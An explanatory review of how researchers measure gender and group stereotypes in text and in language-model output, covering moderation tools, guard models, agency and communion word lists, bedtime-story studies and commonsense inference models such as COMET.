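For the four trained systems, the last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The lexicon has no graded score, so its figure is the average of the share of hateful texts it caught and the share of harmless texts it passed, (39.3% + 47.3%) / 2, or about 0.43. By the same measure, individual human annotators reached 0.99.

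On this test the lexicon did worse than chance. A larger version caught more of the hate, missing 45.7%, but flagged 70.2% of the harmless texts. Much of the English hate the lexicon caught contained the words "gay" or "black", which also caused many of its false alarms. PolyGuard missed almost no hate, partly because it flagged so much. The large Qwen3Guard model clearly made fewer errors of both kinds than the lexicon, so it must have learned something about what the statements mean. Its performance varied by language, and it missed 63.4% of the implicit hate in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

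Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, and they argue for judging messages by what they do rather than by their vocabulary. They acknowledge using the guard models for something other than their intended task, which is judging requests to a chatbot. The test defines "implicit" by vocabulary alone, so that category may include openly stated stereotypes. The results are also stronger evidence about hostile remarks than about stories, because a guard model that flags contempt in a single sentence may still pass a story about a friendly man helping a driver.

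Some of the necessary knowledge may also be outside the passage. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult stranger grooming a child or from an older sibling planning a surprise. No analysis of the message alone can distinguish the two. In a story, an earlier chapter might establish that the man is a parking attendant, and a program that scores each paragraph separately would miss that.

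A classifier that scores one text at a time cannot compare how a model portrays different groups, however well it interprets each text. Suppose a model writes a hundred stories in which men help women park and none in which women help men. Each story may be unobjectionable, and the missing stories cannot affect its score. Researchers can compare the classifier's average scores for women and men across all hundred stories, but they have to build that comparison into the study, and it covers only what the classifier measures. If all the stories are equally polite, a toxicity classifier's scores will show no difference between the groups.

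### Harmless text that mentions a minority

Programs that rely on vocabulary also flag harmless text, and in C4 this error affected some groups much more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialect to classify each page, and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African American English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages, but the differences in removal rates are large.

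The blocklist was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was the kind of material the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage. They warned that models trained on the remaining text would perform poorly on text by and about minorities.

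Classifiers can learn a similar error from their examples. If abusive comments in the training data often contain the word "gay", a classifier may treat the word as a sign of abuse. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, but too few implicitly hateful posts.

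Developers can reduce this error with better training examples. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training sentences made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counts as hateful if the subject is a demographic group and safe if it is an object such as "black blanket". The classifier can then learn that "black" alone is not evidence of hate. Adding 69,000 artificial examples to an earlier version raised its score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But the claims in these templates are explicit, so a classifier learns little from them about claims that readers have to infer.

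Newer training collections use alternatives to C4's word list. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a multilingual collection that identifies adult material using a list of about 3.7 million website entries, used by schools to control internet access. This avoids removing a medical page because of one word, but it doesn't assess how an ordinary website portrays women. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic pages. Dolma, a large open collection from 2024, used a small classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. These newer filters look for sexual or toxic material, so they would keep most stories with implied stereotypes.

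In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters, including C4's list and Dolma's classifier, and three guard models on sentences from the web. C4's list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The guard models showed similar gaps. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 30.1% of the sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 56.5% and 42.1%. Qwen3Guard also flagged 68.3% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 43.6% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

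These rates are so high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Part of the gap between women and men may be justified, since some of the sentences advertised sexual services. To find out whether the flags were reasonable, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately included many sentences on which the programs disagreed, so the true error rates may be lower. Two students are also too few to represent the range of opinion about such text.

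### What moderation tools look for in 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the Perspective service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

OpenAI offers a free alternative that accepts text or images. It returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide defines the categories, which subdivide harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None of the definitions mentions stereotypes. The nearest is hate, which covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on gender, race and several other characteristics. "Women can't park" might qualify under a strict reading. A scene in which a man kindly directs a woman into a parking space contains no hate or harassment, so passing it would be correct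 under these definitions.

Guard models use a wider variety of categories. Llama Guard 3 has fourteen, derived from Meta's usage policy. When Stranisci and colleagues gave it sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, about two thirds of its warnings concerned intellectual property or privacy. MD-Judge, a guard model from academic research, has 66 categories in six broad domains. One domain, "Representation & Toxicity", accounted for 75.1% of its warnings on the same sentences. Qwen3Guard has a category for "Unethical Acts". Both labels are broad enough to cover a stereotype, including an implied one. A category defines what a model should report, but the model still needs everyday knowledge to notice an implied stereotype. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) attributes moderation models' poor results on implicit hate partly to training data dominated by explicit examples.

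Some guard models, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, let developers supply their own policy as a written instruction. A children's publisher could ask for a warning whenever a story implies that girls are less capable than boys. This is more flexible than a fixed set of categories, although *Towards Safer AI Moderation* suggests that combining several policies in one instruction may have weakened ShieldGemma's performance. The publisher would also have to decide which implications count, and the model would still judge each story separately. If the model answers only "unsafe", an editor won't know which passage caused the warning.

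## How well word counts match human readings

A word count doesn't show who did what to whom, but it could still be useful if the listed words mostly appear in stories that people read as warm or assertive. Researchers can check this by comparing the counts with people's judgements of the same stories.

### Agency in single sentences

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) compares ways of telling agentic sentences, which present someone as achieving or leading, from communal ones, which present someone as caring or helpful. The simplest is string matching, which looks for words from a list of agentic words and a list of communal words. In one example, two generated biographies of athletes clearly differ in agency, but string matching finds no agentic or communal words in either, and a sentiment classifier rates both as positive. A sentence can describe an achievement without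 a word like "ambitious" or "assertive", as in "She broke the national record at nineteen."

To test the methods on more text, Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, paraphrase each one twice, once to emphasise achievement (agentic) and once to emphasise social ties or service (communal). Two people then labelled each paraphrase as agentic, communal or neutral. Wan and Chang usually chose the final label by majority, counting the style requested from GPT-3.5 as a third vote. Removing ambiguous cases left 3,724 sentences, and they kept 373 of these for the test, 199 agentic and 174 communal.

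| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 46.65% |
| Always answering "communal" | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 52.28% |
| Always answering "agentic" | 53.35% |
| Earlier agency classifier | 66.49% |
| BERT, trained on the other sentences | 91.69% |

String matching had the same accuracy and F1 scores as a program that always answers "communal", so it evidently gave that answer for all 373 sentences, probably because it rarely found a listed word and used "communal" as the default. Its 46.65% accuracy is therefore just the share of sentences labelled communal, and the lists provided no information about these sentences. Single sentences are a hard test for word lists, which have more chances to find a match in a whole story. The sentiment classifier did slightly worse than always answering "agentic", which is unsurprising, since achieving something and helping someone are both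 positive.

BERT's accuracy on ordinary stories could well be below the 91.69% it scored on this test. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test sentences from the same instructions, so BERT may have learned patterns in GPT-3.5's writing as well as the difference between agency and communion. Removing the ambiguous cases also made the test easier. An earlier classifier of the same size, trained on other text, scored only 66.49%, though the different training text may not be the only reason it did worse.

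Wan and Chang then used BERT to score texts generated from a benchmark of 5,400 prompts. Each prompt asks for a biography, professor review or reference letter and gives the person's name, race and gender. The score is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. For example, one generated review describes Carmen, a Hispanic accounting professor who is "always available for extra help". BERT classed four of its nine sentences as agentic and five as communal, which gives 44.4 − 55.6, or about −11 points. BERT has no neutral category here, so it also classed "You will not be disappointed" as one or the other.

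The benchmark covered versions of ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Mistral. All three wrote more agentically about men than about women in every kind of text, by 6.6 to 11.5 points. Instructing them to avoid this bias often made it worse. In Llama 3's professor reviews, 30% of the sentences about Black women were agentic, compared with 44% of those about White men.

Wan and Chang conclude that the models show more gender bias than human writers. Their results support this best for professor reviews, where the human-written texts had a gap of only 1.9 points. In human-written biographies the gap was 10.1 points, larger than ChatGPT's or Llama 3's. For reference letters they found no large public collection of human-written ones, so they compared the models' letters with letters a model wrote from detailed biographical information.

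These gaps are small compared with BERT's error rate. In ChatGPT's biographies, 42.5% of the sentences about men and 38.3% of those about women were agentic, a difference of 4.2 percentage points, while BERT misclassified 8.3% of the test sentences. If BERT errs at the same rates for men and women, its errors shrink the measured difference slightly and cannot create one. But they could create one if BERT tends to label sentences about women as communal. Wan and Chang tried to prevent this by having GPT-3.5 write both an agentic and a communal version of every training sentence, so that neither label would be associated mainly with one gender.

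### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana and colleagues tested word counts on whole stories. They asked 16 models, ranging from a small version of Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words with a clear moral. Each prompt specified the narrator (one of 12, such as a grandmother or a teacher), the family's country of origin (one of 35), and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They requested five stories for each combination, 67,200 in total, and kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs. Every daughter prompt had a matching son prompt with the same model, narrator and country, so none of these could explain a difference in vocabulary between daughter and son stories.

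The researchers measured differences with the log-rate ratio:

G = ln(r_son / r_daughter)

Here r is the number of listed words or phrases per 1,000 tokens. The rate for agency was 34.88 in stories for sons and 32.14 in stories for daughters, so

G = ln(34.88 / 32.14) ≈ 0.082

A positive G means that the category is more common in stories for sons. For agency words, G was 0.082, and e^0.082 ≈ 1.085, so these words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons. The rates for communion words were 46.00 for sons and 49.33 for daughters. After a statistical adjustment for differences between the matched prompts, G for communion was −0.069, or 6.7% fewer communion words for sons. The adjustment did not change the agency figure of 0.082.

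Because G is a logarithm, swapping sons and daughters changes only its sign, whereas the percentage also changes size, from "8.5% more for sons" to "7.9% fewer for daughters". Logarithms also make it simple to combine two categories by subtraction. Agency minus communion gives 0.082 − (−0.069) = 0.151, and e^0.151 ≈ 1.163, so the ratio of agency words to communion words was 16.3% higher in stories for sons.

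This combined figure can hide differences between models. GPT-4.1 used agency words about equally often for sons and daughters but used fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about the same amount of communion language for both. A developer would have to correct a different problem in each model.

Muthukumarana and colleagues had enough usable stories from 15 of the models, and in all 15 the balance shifted towards agency in sons' stories, though the shift for Mistral 7B was small enough to be due to chance. Averaged across models, agency words were more common and communion words less common in sons' stories for each of the 12 narrators and each of the 35 countries.

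The shift is also small. A typical story contains about six matches for agency and nine for communion. Stories for sons average about 0.5 more agency words and 0.6 fewer communion words, a difference that a parent comparing two stories could not notice. Percentages can exaggerate a difference when the words are rare. Career words were 112% more frequent in stories for sons, but the list has only eight entries, and the researchers found 320 matches, or about one in every 200 stories.

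### What three readers thought

Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people read 50 of the matched pairs to find out whether the counts reflect what people notice. The readers compared the two stories in each pair on qualities including agency, communion, ability and family emphasis, scoring each quality from −2 (much stronger in the first story) to +2 (much stronger in the second). They were told to consider the characters, their actions and the message of the story, and not to rely on individual words.

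The readers mostly agreed with one another. They scored between 0.76 and 0.80 for these four qualities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then took the median of the three scores for each pair and used a rank correlation to compare it with the difference in word counts. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the 50 pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

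| Quality | Change in word use for sons | Correlation between counts and readers |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | −6.7% | 0.672 |
| Agency | +8.5% | 0.249 |
| Family | −3.7% | 0.120 |
| Ability | +13.0% | 0.044 |

Ability has the largest change in vocabulary of the four, but there is almost no correlation between which story in a pair used more ability words and which one readers thought showed more ability. The correlation for communion is much stronger, but its square is 0.45, so word counts account for less than half of the variation in the readers' ranking.

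Fifty pairs are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for communion runs from 0.47 to 0.81, while the intervals for the other three include zero, though a moderate correlation for agency is still possible. All three readers were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with a background in engineering, so they may have agreed partly because they shared assumptions that parents elsewhere would not hold.

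Muthukumarana and colleagues also gave the 50 pairs to a language model, GPT Astra-6, with the same criteria. Its agreement with the readers was weak, between 0.18 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This scale differs from the rank correlation, so the results do not show whether the model did better or worse than the word counts. The weak agreement does suggest that researchers should check a model before using it in place of human readers, even for 200-word stories.

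Comparing pairs one by one is a stricter test than some other studies have used. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) scored sentences by whether their embeddings were closer to those of stereotypically male or stereotypically female words. To validate the score, they showed three people 100 pairs of generated texts. In each pair, a model wrote one text in the voice of someone with a particular personality, such as a narcissist, and the other without a specified personality. The readers found the text with the personality more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. Kumar and colleagues take this as support for their score, but it shows only that readers see a difference between the two kinds of text. A score could reproduce that difference on average and still often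 rank individual pairs wrongly.

### Why communion may be easier to count

*The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019) presented the agency and communion word lists and tested them, but for other purposes. One test checked whether the results agreed with related categories in LIWC, an older and widely used set of dictionaries. Such a check can miss weaknesses that all word lists share.

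The ability list comes from Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021), *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*. They started with words such as "competent", "intelligent" and "educated", then added related words from a lexical database. The resulting dictionaries covered more than 80% of the words that Americans gave when asked to describe social groups. Nicolas and colleagues state that they validated the dictionaries for explicit descriptions of people, and that using them for implicit portrayals would need further validation. Bedtime stories mostly portray characters implicitly. If a girl repairs the village water wheel, readers can see that she is able, and the narrator has no reason to call her "competent".

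One possible explanation for these results, which nobody has tested directly, is that storytellers often name communion but more often show agency and ability through events. A story about kindness tends to contain words such as "kind", "friend" and "together", especially when the prompt asks for a clear moral. A heroine may show agency by crossing a river at night after everyone has told her to stay home, and a word list would need an enormous number of entries to cover all such actions. *Verbs are associated with agency* (Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz, 2023) provides some support for this explanation. It reports that people rate verbs as more agentic than nouns, and that texts with more verbs also contain more agentic words but not more communal ones. If verbs in general convey agency, a list can include only a small fraction of the relevant vocabulary.

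Agency may also depend more on context than communion does. Because word counts ignore the surrounding text, Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025), in *BERTAgent*, trained a language model on sentences that people had rated for agency. In BERTAgent's *Tutorial*, "striving to achieve my goals" scores 0.73 and "struggling to achieve my goals" scores −0.67, though a list containing "achieve" and "goals" would find two matches in each. "Hard working individual" scores 0.44 and "hardly working individual" scores −0.57. The model still makes mistakes, scoring "They submitted to his will" at −0.08, close to the 0.04 for "They submitted a paper". Communion words can mislead too, as when a wolf pretends to be a kind grandmother, but perhaps less often in stories for small children.

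Simpler explanations may also account for part of the pattern. Family words appear about once per story, so one extra mention of a grandmother can change the result for a pair. Most heroes of bedtime stories solve their problem, which may leave little difference in ability for readers or word counts to detect. However, low word frequency alone does not explain the result for ability, because a story contains about four ability words.

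### A shift in vocabulary and the meaning of a story

Despite the weak correlations, even a vocabulary difference of half a word per story is reliable, because random variation between stories almost cancels out across more than 60,000 of them. The difference also counts against the models under the standard that Muthukumarana and colleagues proposed, since the prompts gave no reason for it. But they describe their results mainly as differences in language use, not as direct measurements of what the characters do.

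More stories would not settle what the difference means. If the models gave sons fiercer dragons and described the dragons as determined and powerful, the agency count would rise in stories for sons even if the boys and girls in the stories acted the same way. Averaging over more stories would not remove this error, because it would affect every story in the same direction. The listener's gender may also differ from the hero's, since a story for a daughter can be about a boy.

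Even a word count that matched the readers' scores perfectly would not identify an implied claim, because the readers also scored each story as a whole. Their scores show which story contained more agency, but not which character acted or what a reader might conclude about women from the story.

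## Using a commonsense inference model to find bias in stories

A commonsense inference model predicts what a reader would conclude from a character's actions, for example that a girl who repairs a water wheel is capable. It takes a short description of an event and generates phrases about what the people involved are like, what they want and how they feel. Researchers can then compare the traits it infers for female and male characters, rather than the words in their stories.

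### Motives in film scripts

Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) used this approach on films in *Event2Mind*, three years before Huang and colleagues used it on generated stories. They collected nearly 25,000 event phrases, such as "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee", from stories, blogs and a list of idioms. "PersonX" stands for whoever performs the action. For each phrase, three paid online workers wrote why PersonX might do this, how PersonX would probably feel afterwards, and how anyone else affected would feel. For the cup of coffee, their answers included wanting to wake up and feeling alert. Rashkin and colleagues then trained a neural network on the answers to suggest motives and feelings for events that nobody had annotated.

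The researchers applied the network to scene descriptions from 772 film scripts with more than 21,000 characters. In *Pretty Woman*, for example, Vivian sits on her bed, lost in thought. Given this event with "PersonX" in place of her name, the network inferred that PersonX was sad or worried. The researchers scored the ten most likely inferences for each event with the LIWC dictionaries and tested which categories were associated with women's actions and which with men's. Women appeared in only 29.4% of scenes, so they adjusted for the amount of text about each character.

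Women's inferred motives more often concerned friends, family, food, the body and sex, while men's more often concerned achievement, power, risk, anger and death. The results were similar when Rashkin and colleagues used the workers' own answers instead of the network's, so the pattern did not come from the network alone. The workers saw only "PersonX" and were not told a character's gender, although they may have pictured one.

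### ATOMIC and COMET

Event2Mind covers motives and feelings but not traits. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) added traits and several other kinds of inference. It contains 877,108 if-then statements about 24,313 events. Up to three workers answered each question about an event, and each could give up to four answers. Sap and colleagues asked people because writers tend to leave out what everybody knows, so everyday knowledge is hard to extract from text.

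Each statement links an event to an inference through one of nine relations. An "x" at the start of a relation's name refers to PersonX, and an "o" refers to other people.

| Relation | What it describes | Event | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAttr | What PersonX is like | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | PersonX is helpful |
| xIntent | Why PersonX does it | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | PersonX wanted to be helpful |
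| xNeed | What PersonX must do first | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | PersonX needs to put the coffee in the filter |
| xWant | What PersonX wants to do next | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | PersonX will want to chat with PersonY |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | PersonX gets thanked |
| xReact | How PersonX feels | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | PersonX will feel good |
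| oReact | How others feel | PersonX makes PersonY's coffee | PersonY will be grateful |
| oWant | What others want to do next | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | PersonY will compliment PersonX back |
| oEffect | What happens to others | PersonX pays PersonY a compliment | PersonY will smile |

None of ATOMIC's nine relations describes what PersonY is like. For "PersonX guides PersonY into a parking space", ATOMIC could record that PersonX is helpful and PersonY is grateful, but it has no relation for "PersonY is a poor driver". This is a serious gap when looking for stereotypes about people who receive help.

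ATOMIC also cannot list every event that might occur in a story. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, addressed this by training a language model, OpenAI's original GPT, to extend the collection. One training example consists of the event "PersonX goes to the mall", the relation xIntent and the answer "to buy clothes". COMET receives the event and the relation and has to generate the answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

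ℒ = −Σₜ log p(oₜ | event, relation, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the tokens of the worker's answer. The loss is low when COMET assigns a high probability to the answers that people gave. GPT had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, which improved the results. With ten inferences per event, human judges found 56.5% plausible, compared with 49.5% for a version of COMET without that earlier training.

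COMET does better when it generates only its most likely inference. The figures below are the percentages of inferences that judges found plausible for events outside the training data.

| Inference | One per event | Ten per event | Workers' answers in ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonX's traits | 77.0% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| PersonX's intentions | 89.6% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| PersonX's feelings | 92.2% | 76.2% | 95.2% |
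| Other people's feelings | 69.8% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| All nine relations | 77.5% | 56.5% | 86.2% |

When COMET makes one inference per event, the traits it infers are almost as plausible as the workers' answers. It is much worse at inferring other people's feelings. When it made ten of these inferences per event, judges rejected more than 60% of them.

### From a spaghetti story to a list of traits

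Huang and colleagues used COMET to study gender in generated stories. They further trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 short stories about everyday events. The resulting model wrote 9,796 stories from titles, averaging about 37 tokens each. For comparison, the researchers analysed human-written stories with the same titles.

In one story, Tina makes spaghetti for her boyfriend and is proud of it. He eats the whole plate and praises it, but when Tina tries some she finds it disgusting. She is touched that he pretended to like it. The analysis has five steps:

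1. A coreference program, which works out which words refer to the same character, groups "Tina", "she" and "herself". Tina has more mentions than her boyfriend, so she counts as the protagonist.
2. The pronouns "she" and "her" identify the protagonist as female. Stories without a clear gender drop out of the comparison.
3. The program records who acts in each sentence and who is acted on. Tina acts when she cooks, and her boyfriend acts when he eats.
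4. Placeholders replace the characters' names and other mentions. The first sentence becomes "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA."
5. COMET generates inferences from each sentence. For the spaghetti story, these include that the protagonist is friendly and wants to feed someone, and that CharacterA feels grateful.

The inferences cover the protagonist's traits, motives and feelings, how the protagonist's actions make others feel, and how others' actions make the protagonist feel. We can't conclude anything about women from "friendly" alone, and COMET would generate the same trait if Tom had made the spaghetti. Huang and colleagues look for bias by comparing the inferences for all female protagonists with those for all male protagonists.

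Of the generated stories, 2,078 had a female protagonist and 3,619 had a male one. The remaining 4,099 had no clear gender, mostly because the narrator was "I" or "we". Among stories with a clear gender, 63.5% had a male protagonist, compared with 57.5% of the human-written stories (4,231 male and 3,127 female), so the imbalance was larger in the generated stories. Lin and Li emphasise this imbalance in their summary of the study, but it comes from counting pronouns in step 2, before any COMET inference.

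Errors in the early steps can affect later results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that coreference programs can have gender biases, but suggest this may matter less in short stories. If a program failed to connect "she" with "the mechanic", a story about a female mechanic could drop out of the sample, making the remaining stories about women look more stereotyped.

### How the inferences become scores

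COMET may describe one protagonist as "clever" and another as "studious", so the researchers need a way to place different words on a common scale. Huang and colleagues used word embeddings to measure how close each inferred trait is to a lexicon for intellect or appearance:

S(x, L) = (1 / |L|) Σ_{a ∈ L} cos(e(x), e(a))

Here x is a word from the inferred traits, L is the lexicon, |L| is the number of words in it, and e(x) is the vector for x. The score is the average cosine similarity between x and the words in the lexicon. Suppose the intellect lexicon contained only "intelligent", "wise" and "educated", and "clever" had similarities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 with them. The intellect score for "clever" would be (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.5.

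This method works badly for power, because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" have similar vectors. Huang and colleagues therefore used the difference between two averages, with A as a list of words for strength and B as a list of words for weakness:

power = (1 / |A|) Σ_{a ∈ A} e(a) − (1 / |B|) Σ_{b ∈ B} e(b)

A trait's power score is the cosine similarity between its vector and this difference. The vectors below are invented and have two numbers each, while the real vectors have 300.

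| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| powerful | (4, 3) |
| dominant | (4, 1) |
| weak | (4, −3) |
| submissive | (4, −1) |
| needy | (4, −3) |

The strength words average (4, 2) and the weakness words average (4, −2), so the power axis is their difference, (0, 4). The subtraction removes the first number, which all the words share. The score for "needy" is (4 × 0 + (−3) × 4) / (5 × 4) = −0.6, which correctly places it on the weakness side. Comparing "needy" directly with "powerful" would give (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28, which would wrongly count as a mild association with power.

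Finally, the researchers converted the scores to z-scores by subtracting the overall average and dividing by the standard deviation, and took the median for each gender. A median of 0.1 for men would mean that the typical trait inferred for a man scored a tenth of a standard deviation above average. This scale shows which gender scored higher, but not how noticeable the difference would be to a reader.

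### What the comparison found

The traits inferred for male protagonists were closer to the intellect words, and those inferred for female protagonists were closer to the appearance words. Both differences also occurred in human-written stories, but the appearance difference was larger in GPT-2's stories. Huang and colleagues also calculated power scores but drew no conclusion from them in their discussion.

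To compare feelings, Huang and colleagues used a lexicon that rates words by how pleasant they are and how much excitement they express. Overall, the feelings inferred for female and male protagonists did not differ on either measure. But female protagonists were more likely to make other characters feel good, and male protagonists reacted with more excitement to what others did. The finding about female protagonists depends on inferences about other people's feelings, which Bosselut and colleagues found much less reliable than those about PersonX's own feelings. Huang and colleagues do not report how many inferences they used per sentence, so the error rate is uncertain.

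The motives inferred for women were more often related to the body, sex and family, and those inferred for men to leisure, money, power, risk and death. Motives related to risk, death and anxiety were statistically linked to gender in GPT-2's stories but not in the human-written ones.

GPT-2 learned to write these stories from ROCStories, so its stories predictably share many patterns with human ones. The additional differences suggest that the model does more than reproduce the imbalance in its examples. They could come from GPT-2's earlier training on web pages, or from a tendency to exaggerate the patterns in ROCStories. The study does not separate these explanations.

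The results resemble those for film scripts, where women's motives also concerned family and the body, and men's concerned power and risk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both studies sorted motives with LIWC and relied on answers from online workers. ATOMIC and Event2Mind also took some event phrases from ROCStories.

### How much the inferences add

Huang and colleagues ran two tests of whether a program could guess the protagonist's gender. In one, which checked whether the placeholders had hidden it, a simple classifier counted the words in one anonymised sentence. It was right 57% of the time, which they took as a sign that little gender information remained in the wording. In the other, BERT received all the inferences about a story's protagonist and was right 68.15% of the time. The researchers concluded that the implicit bias was strong enough to reveal the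 protagonist's gender.

It is tempting to read the difference of 11 percentage points as the contribution of commonsense inference, but BERT is a much more capable classifier than a word counter, and it also had information from a whole story instead of one sentence. Suppose a program guesses gender correctly from 57% of individual sentences, and its errors are independent. If it takes a majority vote over the five sentences of a story, it will be right

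0.57⁵ + 5 × 0.57⁴ × 0.43 + 10 × 0.57³ × 0.43² ≈ 63%

of the time. More than half of the difference would then disappear without COMET or BERT. Errors within a real story are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues do not report whether the test sets contained equal numbers of female and male protagonists. In a balanced test, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 68.15% would be a clear improvement. If the test had the same proportions as the generated stories, always answering "male" would score about 63.5%, and BERT's advantage would be about 4.6 points. If the sentences in the sentence test came from stories with the human-written proportions, always answering "male" would score about 57.5%, slightly better than the classifier.

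A fairer test would give the same classifier the same stories twice, once as anonymised text and once as inferences. Even then, the inferences could not contain more information about gender than the anonymised text, because COMET generates them from that text alone. Information theory expresses this as

I(G; C) ≤ I(G; T)

where G is the protagonist's gender, T is the anonymised text, C is COMET's output, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. COMET can make information easier for a weak classifier to use, but a sufficiently good classifier would do at least as well with the text.

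The inferences describe the differences in terms people can understand. A classifier trained on the text might reveal that "made spaghetti for" is more common in stories about women, while COMET connects that event to being friendly and wanting to feed someone. The pipeline also recovers some information that word counts lose. It distinguishes the character who acts from the one who is acted on, uses everyday knowledge, and compares women with men across thousands of stories.

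The last step is still a word-based measure, though it counts or compares inferred words instead of the story's own. It also relies on inferences that COMET makes from one sentence at a time. A reader of the spaghetti story may conclude that Tina is a bad cook, but COMET would need the first sentence as well to infer this, because the sentence in which she finds the food disgusting doesn't identify who made it.

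Huang and colleagues report no check of whether human readers would infer the same traits from the stories. Bosselut and colleagues' judges assessed short event phrases rather than what readers infer from whole stories. Checking against readers matters because a plausible word-based measure can fail, as the ability lexicon did when Muthukumarana and colleagues compared it with three readers' judgements of bedtime stories.

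The pipeline also leaves researchers to state any claim about a group themselves. It produces "friendly" for Tina and a median appearance score for female protagonists, and the researchers interpret the scores as showing a stereotype about women. Another researcher could interpret the same scores differently, and the pipeline's output wouldn't show who was right.

### Stereotypes in the inference model

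If COMET has learned stereotypes of its own, it may add bias to its description of a story. Huang and colleagues recognise this and leave it to future work, suggesting that researchers could change COMET's training data to reduce it.

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday knowledge partly contributed by web users. They took more than 100,000 entries that mention one of 329 groups, including professions, religions and nationalities. A sentiment classifier rated 4.5% of these entries as positive or negative. A second classifier, which measures how favourably a statement presents a group, rated 3.4% as positive or negative. One entry connects "lawyer" with "dishonest". The researchers also counted favourable generalisations, such as the claim that British people are brilliant.

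A version of COMET trained on ConceptNet had similar problems, and generated the statement that Muslims cause terrorism. Retraining COMET on only the entries that the classifiers had rated as neutral raised the share of its statements that human judges considered neutral from 55.8% to 60.5%, but lowered the share they considered valid from 55.8% to 49.9%. Removing every positive or negative statement evidently also removed some useful knowledge.

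Huang and colleagues used the relations from ATOMIC, so these figures do not apply directly to their study. Many ConceptNet entries describe categories of people, such as lawyers, so contributors can state stereotypes about them. ATOMIC's workers described what PersonX is like after a particular action, without knowing which groups PersonX belonged to.

In *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*, Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested COMET trained on ATOMIC, along with two versions of GPT-2 trained for related tasks. They replaced the placeholder PersonX with a member of a named group, using 71 group labels and about 100 everyday situations. One model inferred from "A Cuban person needs help" that the person then gets a job. One annotator saw a stereotype about Cubans having problems with work, while another saw none.

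The annotators recognised a stereotype in about 28% of the inferences, with similar rates for all three models. Inferences about social class, politics and nationality contained stereotypes more often than those about gender, race and religion. For the label "woman", the rate was below 10%. This is somewhat reassuring for a study of gender, although a change in a small share of inferences could still shift an average. The rates are uncertain because the four annotators were the researchers, and they agreed completely about whether an inference was a stereotype in only 21.8% of the examples they compared.

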